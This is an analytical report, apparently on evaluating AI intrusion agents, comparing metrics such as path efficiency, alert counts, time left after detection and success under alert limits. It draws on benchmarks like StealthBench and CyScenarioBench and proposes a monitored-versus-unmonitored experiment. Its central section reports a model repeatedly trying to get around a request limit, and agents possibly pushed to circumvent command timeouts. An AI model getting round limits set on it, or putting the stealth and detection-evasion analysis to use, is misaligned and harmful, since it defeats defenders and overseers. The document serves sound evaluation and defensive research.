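Researchers measuring the security of networks, rather than the skill of attackers, found a related weakness in shortest paths. In *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche monitored a real system with about 700 users and more than a hundred workstations. They took 385 daily snapshots over 13 months from June 1995. A later journal version, *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security* (Ortalo et al., 1999), reported on nearly two years of monitoring.

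From each snapshot they built a "privilege graph", a kind of attack graph in which each link is a way for somebody with one set of privileges to obtain another, such as by guessing a password. They gave each link a success rate, λ, and assumed that an attacker who spends an amount of effort e on it succeeds with probability

P(e) = 1 − exp(−λe)

The average effort needed for that link is then 1/λ. The average effort for a whole attack also depends on how the attacker chooses among links, so they compared three assumptions. In the first, the attacker always takes the path with the lowest total effort. In the second, the attacker remembers every untried option and can return to it. In the third, the attacker considers only the options at the point just reached and never goes back.

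An invented example shows how much the choice of measurement matters. A network has one route to the goal, with two links that each take 10 units of effort on average. Somebody then accidentally opens a second route, whose first link is equally easy but whose last link takes 100 units.

| Attacker | Average effort before | Average effort after |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the shortest path | 20 | 20 |
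| Remembers every option | 20 | 18.5 |
| Never goes back | 20 | 60 |

The network is now slightly less secure because there are two ways in, but only the attacker with a memory finds it easier to break into. The shortest path is the same as before. The attacker who never goes back often gets stuck with the hard link, which makes the network look three times as secure.

Much the same happened on the real system, where the shortest path changed only three times in 13 months across the two targets studied. In October 1995, one user made a sensitive file writable by everybody. The estimated effort of reaching full administrator control fell by 27% for an attacker with a memory, but the shortest path stayed the same. Two months earlier, another user's mistake had opened attacks through nearly 600 other accounts and added 3,445 paths to the second target. The estimated effort for an attacker who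 never goes back more than doubled, wrongly suggesting that security had improved.

Ortalo and colleagues rejected the shortest path as a model of an attacker because finding it requires knowing the whole graph, which an attacker could learn only by already holding the privileges in it. They found the measure based on memory the most plausible of the three, but they couldn't compute it on days when the number of paths rose sharply, which were probably the days when an administrator most needed it. They also chose the success rates somewhat arbitrarily, in four levels a factor of ten apart.

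An effort measure that includes every route suits AI intrusion agents better than a shortest path, since agents like those at Hugging Face try many leads and return to old ones. But it still requires a complete map, and it describes the network more than the agent. Evaluators could use it to compare the difficulty of two ranges whose layouts they know well.

### Repeats, costs and hours

Whether an evaluator needs a map to measure the share of redundant steps depends on the definition of "redundant". If it means every step off the best route, the measure is the path-length ratio in another form, with a ratio of 0.2 becoming 80% redundancy, so it still requires a map. If it means repeating an action whose result the agent already had, the evaluator can count the repeats from the log alone.

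Redundant steps are mostly failures of memory, which an instruction to be quiet is unlikely to fix. But an attacker can add software that keeps better notes, so the share of redundant steps could still fall quickly. It is also doubtful that this share predicts detection, since some repeats are hard to notice and others result from failure. It should therefore stay diagnostic, helping to explain a result without changing the verdict. A developer could use it to estimate how much a better memory would raise a model's success rate.

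Cost per compromise can't be a better predictor than success and cost together, because it is calculated from them. It should still qualify a verdict by affecting how serious a finding is or which safeguards follow. A model that breaks into a network for $168 can threaten far more organisations than one that needs $12,500.

Dawson and Wood's StealthBench results give some idea of how much noise changes this number. They calculated the cost of each solved task, and of each task solved without a lapse in stealth.

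| Model | Cost per solved task | Cost per task solved without a lapse |
|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.2 | $0.31 | $0.54 |
| Kimi K3 | $0.32 | $0.55 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | $0.38 | $0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.53 | $0.87 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | $0.60 | $0.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $0.72 | $1.08 |
| Trinity Large | $0.76 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $1.12 | $2.05 |

The order is nearly the same in both columns, and only two pairs of neighbours swap places. Knowing how stealthy the models were would hardly have changed an evaluator's ranking by cost. This modestly supports the view that success and cost are enough, but the tasks were short, the network had no defender, and language models judged the stealth.

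Time to goal should affect a verdict only when it is short. If an agent finishes before a typical security team could detect and respond to it, that is good evidence of danger to defended networks, and checking this doesn't require a map. A slow run is poor evidence of safety, because a newer model or more copies running at once could be faster. Telling an agent to spread out its actions can also make it much slower, and possibly harder to notice.

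### Counting what a defender could notice

The number of noticeable events before an agent reaches its goal is a more promising predictor than the number of steps. In one StealthBench task, an agent had to prove that it could misuse a system for managing user accounts. Trinity took 32 steps and created one harmless test account. GPT-5.6 Sol took 16 steps and changed and deleted all five existing accounts. By step count, Sol was twice as efficient, but its run was far more likely to attract attention.

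Efficiency and stealth can get mixed up in a model's reasoning. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly told itself to be "careful" on a task that limited its requests. Dawson and Wood found that it meant not using up its requests too quickly, while it kept trying to get around the limit.

However, the same actions can produce different numbers of alerts under different monitoring. AISI's autonomous agent set off no alerts in one commercial product and several in another. *Building an Adaptive Agentic Cybersecurity System with NVIDIA Nemotron* describes NVIDIA's tests with the security company CrowdStrike, in which two AI systems wrote detection rules from a recorded attack. All the rules they deployed had detected the recorded attack. Against eight new attacks of the same kind, only 5 of one system's 11 rules and 10 of the other's 35 detected anything. Even so, the rules that fired on attacks but not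 on harmless traffic detected all eight attacks for one system and seven for the other. An intrusion could thus set off very few rules and still be detected. The tests covered one type of attack with little ordinary traffic, and both companies sell products in this area.

It is also unclear how much telling agents to be stealthy would change the count. None of StealthBench's instructions mentioned stealth. But Dawson and Wood based the tasks on real incidents, and they write that agents made such mistakes "even when explicitly instructed otherwise".

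In Balassone and colleagues' tests, the attacker imitated groups including APT28, which they describe as aggressive, and APT29, which they call "ultra-stealthy". On the company network, the APT29 imitation took longer to set off a first alert than the APT28 imitation, whichever model was defending. The order was reversed against Opus on the military network, so the differences may be chance. None of the 20 runs included classic evasion such as disguising traffic or erasing traces.

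The number of noticeable events should affect a verdict only if the evaluator told the agent to stay quiet and described the sensors to it. A low count under those conditions is worrying, but a high count from an agent with no reason to be quiet is weak evidence that it can't avoid notice.

### Time left after detection

The time between detection and the goal shows whether defenders could have acted. An evaluator can measure it on a cyber range where someone watches for intrusions but doesn't intervene. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in all ten runs, and the watcher recognises the intrusion in five of them, with 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8 hours to spare. A team that needed four hours to respond could have stopped two runs, which would have lowered the agent's success rate to 80%, while a team that needed half an hour could have stopped all five and lowered it to 50%.

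This measure passes the test about unknown routes, and one set of runs gives an estimate for any response time. But it assumes that the response works, and in the experiments with AI defenders described earlier, the time of the first alert predicted the outcome poorly. The evaluator also has to record when defenders recognize the intrusion instead of when the first alert appears. The agent should be told to be quiet, because that would probably shorten the time left. With these precautions, the measure can qualify a verdict by showing how fast a response would need to be.

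### Success under a limit on alerts

Evaluators can also tell the agent that its run will end after a certain number of alerts, then record how often it succeeds. They don't need a map for this. The instruction gives the agent a reason to be quiet, so it is part of the measurement. As of July, AISI's ranges had no penalty for alerts.

The limit strongly affects the result. The table assumes that each noticeable action has a 2% chance of setting off an alert and that the agent reaches its goal if it stays within the limit.

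| Alerts allowed | Success with 20 actions | Success with 100 actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 13% |
| Up to 2 | 99% | 68% |
| Up to 5 | over 99.9% | 98% |

Taking five times as many actions puts an agent at a serious disadvantage if the limit on alerts is strict, but at almost none if it is lenient. A security team that examines one alert in 20 would let 19 pass, on average, before examining one, so a limit of zero would make many defenders seem better than they are. Evaluators should report success under several limits, along with the rules that produced the alerts.

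If evaluators can't test an agent against responders, they should use this measurement to decide whether to describe it as dangerous to defended networks. An agent that fails under the limit should still keep its rating for hardened targets, since many networks have nobody reading alerts.

| Measurement | Predicts success against defenders better than success and cost? | Stable if the agent is told to be quiet? | Possible without a full map? | Role in a verdict |
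|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-length ratio | Doubtful | Unknown | No | Diagnostic |
| Share of redundant steps | Doubtful | Probably | Yes, if it counts exact repeats | Diagnostic |
| Cost per compromise | No, it combines them | Would probably rise | Yes | Qualifies |
| Time to goal | Probably, if short | No | Yes | Qualifies, but only as evidence of danger |
| Noticeable events before the goal | Probably, for known sensors | Unclear | Yes | Qualifies, if the agent had a reason to be quiet |
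| Time between detection and goal | Only if the response works | Probably not | Yes | Qualifies |
| Success under a limit on alerts | Probably | Yes, the instruction is built in | Yes | Decides, if there is no test with responders |

The answers about prediction are judgements from limited evidence, because nobody has yet run the experiment that would settle them.

### How Irregular scores an intrusion

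Irregular's CyScenarioBench already separates several of these measurements. It tests models on single tasks, on one branch of an attack tree, and on whole campaigns with several possible paths. The main result is whether the model succeeds. Additional metrics include how far the model strays from the best decisions and how often it invents impossible events, and Irregular also records dead ends and wrong turns. It is sensible to treat path efficiency as an additional metric, particularly because Irregular calls its own tools for tracking errors over long runs coarse.

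CyScenarioBench also includes monitoring tools that respond to the attacker, so its success rates may reflect some resistance from defenders. However, the published averages don't separate out the runs in which those tools responded.

SOLVE+, Irregular's other system, rates the scenario instead of the agent. Before testing any model, experts divide the scenario into steps and rate how difficult each would be for a person. They rate five abilities separately at each step: gathering information, finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them, deceiving people and staying hidden. If c₁ to c₅ are those ratings, then

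step score = ln(e^c₁ + e^c₂ + … + e^c₅ − 4)

A step's score depends mostly on the hardest ability it requires. A step rated 3.0 for exploitation alone scores 3.0, and one rated 3.0 for both exploitation and staying hidden scores 3.7. Irregular uses the same kind of formula to combine the steps into a scenario score, then adds up to two points for the planning needed to coordinate the operation.

Making stealth as difficult as the hardest technical ability in a step adds only about 0.7, which is easy to overlook in a total. In Irregular's example based on APT29, the scenario scores 5.4, a medium difficulty. The two hardest steps score 3.0 and 3.4, and staying hidden contributes almost nothing to either. This is why Irregular publishes the scores for each step. Completing the scenario would show that a model had considerable skill, but it would show little about whether the model could hide.

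Ratings fixed in advance also apply only if the agent follows the planned steps. If it finds a way around the step rated 3.4, its success doesn't show that it could have done that step.

Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra show why separate scores are useful.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real software and hardware, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real software and hardware, Medium | 15% | 30% |
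| Real software and hardware, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real software and hardware, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage scenarios (CyScenarioBench) | 27% | 59% |
| Short challenges, network attacks | 94% | 100% |
| Short challenges, finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Short challenges, evasion | 51% | 52% |

Both models did better on the Hard targets than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's predicted difficulty doesn't match the difficulty for models very well. Astra succeeded at least once on 9 of the 10 multi-stage scenarios.

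Astra solved 20 of the 22 short challenges at least once. It had perfect averages in the two subjects other than evasion, so both unsolved challenges must have been about evasion. An attacker therefore can't count on repeated attempts to make up for Astra's 52% average in evasion, because more attempts may achieve nothing against some forms of monitoring. A single average across all the short challenges would have hidden this, and so would a path-length ratio.

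### Two models with the same result

Two invented models, V and W, illustrate what the ratio adds once an evaluator has tested them against responders. Both always succeed on an undefended network, at $200 a run. The shortest known route has 18 steps. V takes 20 steps, for a ratio of 0.9, and W takes 90, for a ratio of 0.2.

The evaluator then runs each model 200 times on the same network with a security team responding. Each succeeds in 60 runs, or 30%.

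This can happen if V's short route includes a login to a closely watched server. Suppose that login has a 69% chance of getting V stopped, and each of its other 19 steps has a 0.1% chance. V then gets through about 30% of the time. W avoids the server and takes 90 steps, each with a 1.3% chance of getting it stopped, so it gets through about 31% of the time.

The models are equally dangerous on this network, and a compromise costs the attacker at most about $670 with either. An evaluator who knows this has no reason to rate V above W because of their ratios.

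Without the defended test, the evaluator would have to guess. Assuming a 2% risk for every step would give V a 67% chance of success and W a 16% chance, making V appear four times as dangerous. That would be wrong here, but it might be right for other pairs of models if most wasted steps carry a similar risk. The ratio is therefore some evidence where no defended test exists, but an evaluator could usually get a better estimate by going through the logs of the undefended runs and counting the actions that a sensor would have recorded.

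The ratio could also be of some use when a defended test is very small. One success in three runs is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, so other evidence could still narrow the estimate. With 200 runs, the margin is about six percentage points either way, and other evidence could narrow it only slightly.

The ratio does help predict how the next version of W would perform. If W needed half as many steps at the same risk per step, its success rate would rise to about 55%. But V might improve even more, despite having almost no steps to cut. If V found a way around the watched server, it would succeed about 98% of the time. To predict that improvement, a developer would need to know which step gets V caught.

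### An experiment to settle it

Researchers could find out which measurements predict success by running the same agents on monitored and unmonitored copies of several networks. Ortalo and colleagues ruled out this kind of direct check in the 1990s because real attacks were too rare to compare with their measures, and hired attackers would have had to attack an unchanging system many times. AI intrusion agents make those repeated attacks practical.

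Six agents would each attack both copies of each of six networks under two sets of instructions, one giving the agent only the goal and one also telling it to avoid detection. Ten runs of each combination would make 1,440 runs. They would cost about $242,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run on Zero Energy. At its median time of 15.4 hours per run, they would take less than three weeks with 50 runs going at once.

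The responders would probably cost the most, because half of the runs, or about 11,000 hours, would need somebody ready to act. AI defenders would be cheaper, but researchers would have to check some of the results with human teams.

Both copies of a network should have the same passwords, firewalls and software, and defenders should not be able to strengthen them beforehand. Otherwise that strengthening could explain the difference between their results, as it largely did in the experiments with AI defenders. Sensors should record events on both copies, but nobody should read the records from the unmonitored one. The monitored copy also needs ordinary traffic and some shifts with no attack, so that defenders can't assume every alert is real.

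The agents also need equal time. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues have come closest to this design, but their attacker had far more time on the undefended military network than in either defended run. Their study also used only one attacking model, so it couldn't show whether more efficient models do better against defenders.

The software that runs the agents can also distort the results, so an experiment about stealth has to use software that lets them wait. StealthBench stopped any command after 30 seconds, although some of its targets required a 60-second wait between attempts. Dawson and Wood think this may have pushed agents to get around the limits instead of waiting.

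For the first of the three tests, the researchers would fit a model on five of the six networks that predicts success on the monitored copies from success and cost on the unmonitored copies. They would then use it to predict success on the monitored copy of the sixth network, and repeat this until they had left out each network once. Suppose these predictions missed by an average of 20 percentage points. If adding the number of noticeable events cut the error to 12 points, and adding the path-length ratio as well cut it only to 11.8, the number of events would belong in verdicts but the ratio would not.

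Testing agents with and without instructions to stay quiet would show how much of their noise was avoidable. If agents told to stay quiet made just as much noise, or made less but stopped reaching the goal, the noise would be better evidence of a real limitation, at least until somebody built better tools for hiding.

The same runs would also test how much the ratio depends on the evaluator's map. The researchers could calculate the ratio after half of the runs, using the best routes found by then, and again after all of them. If routes found later changed the agents' ranking, a developer couldn't safely base a verdict on the ratio, even if it had predicted success well.
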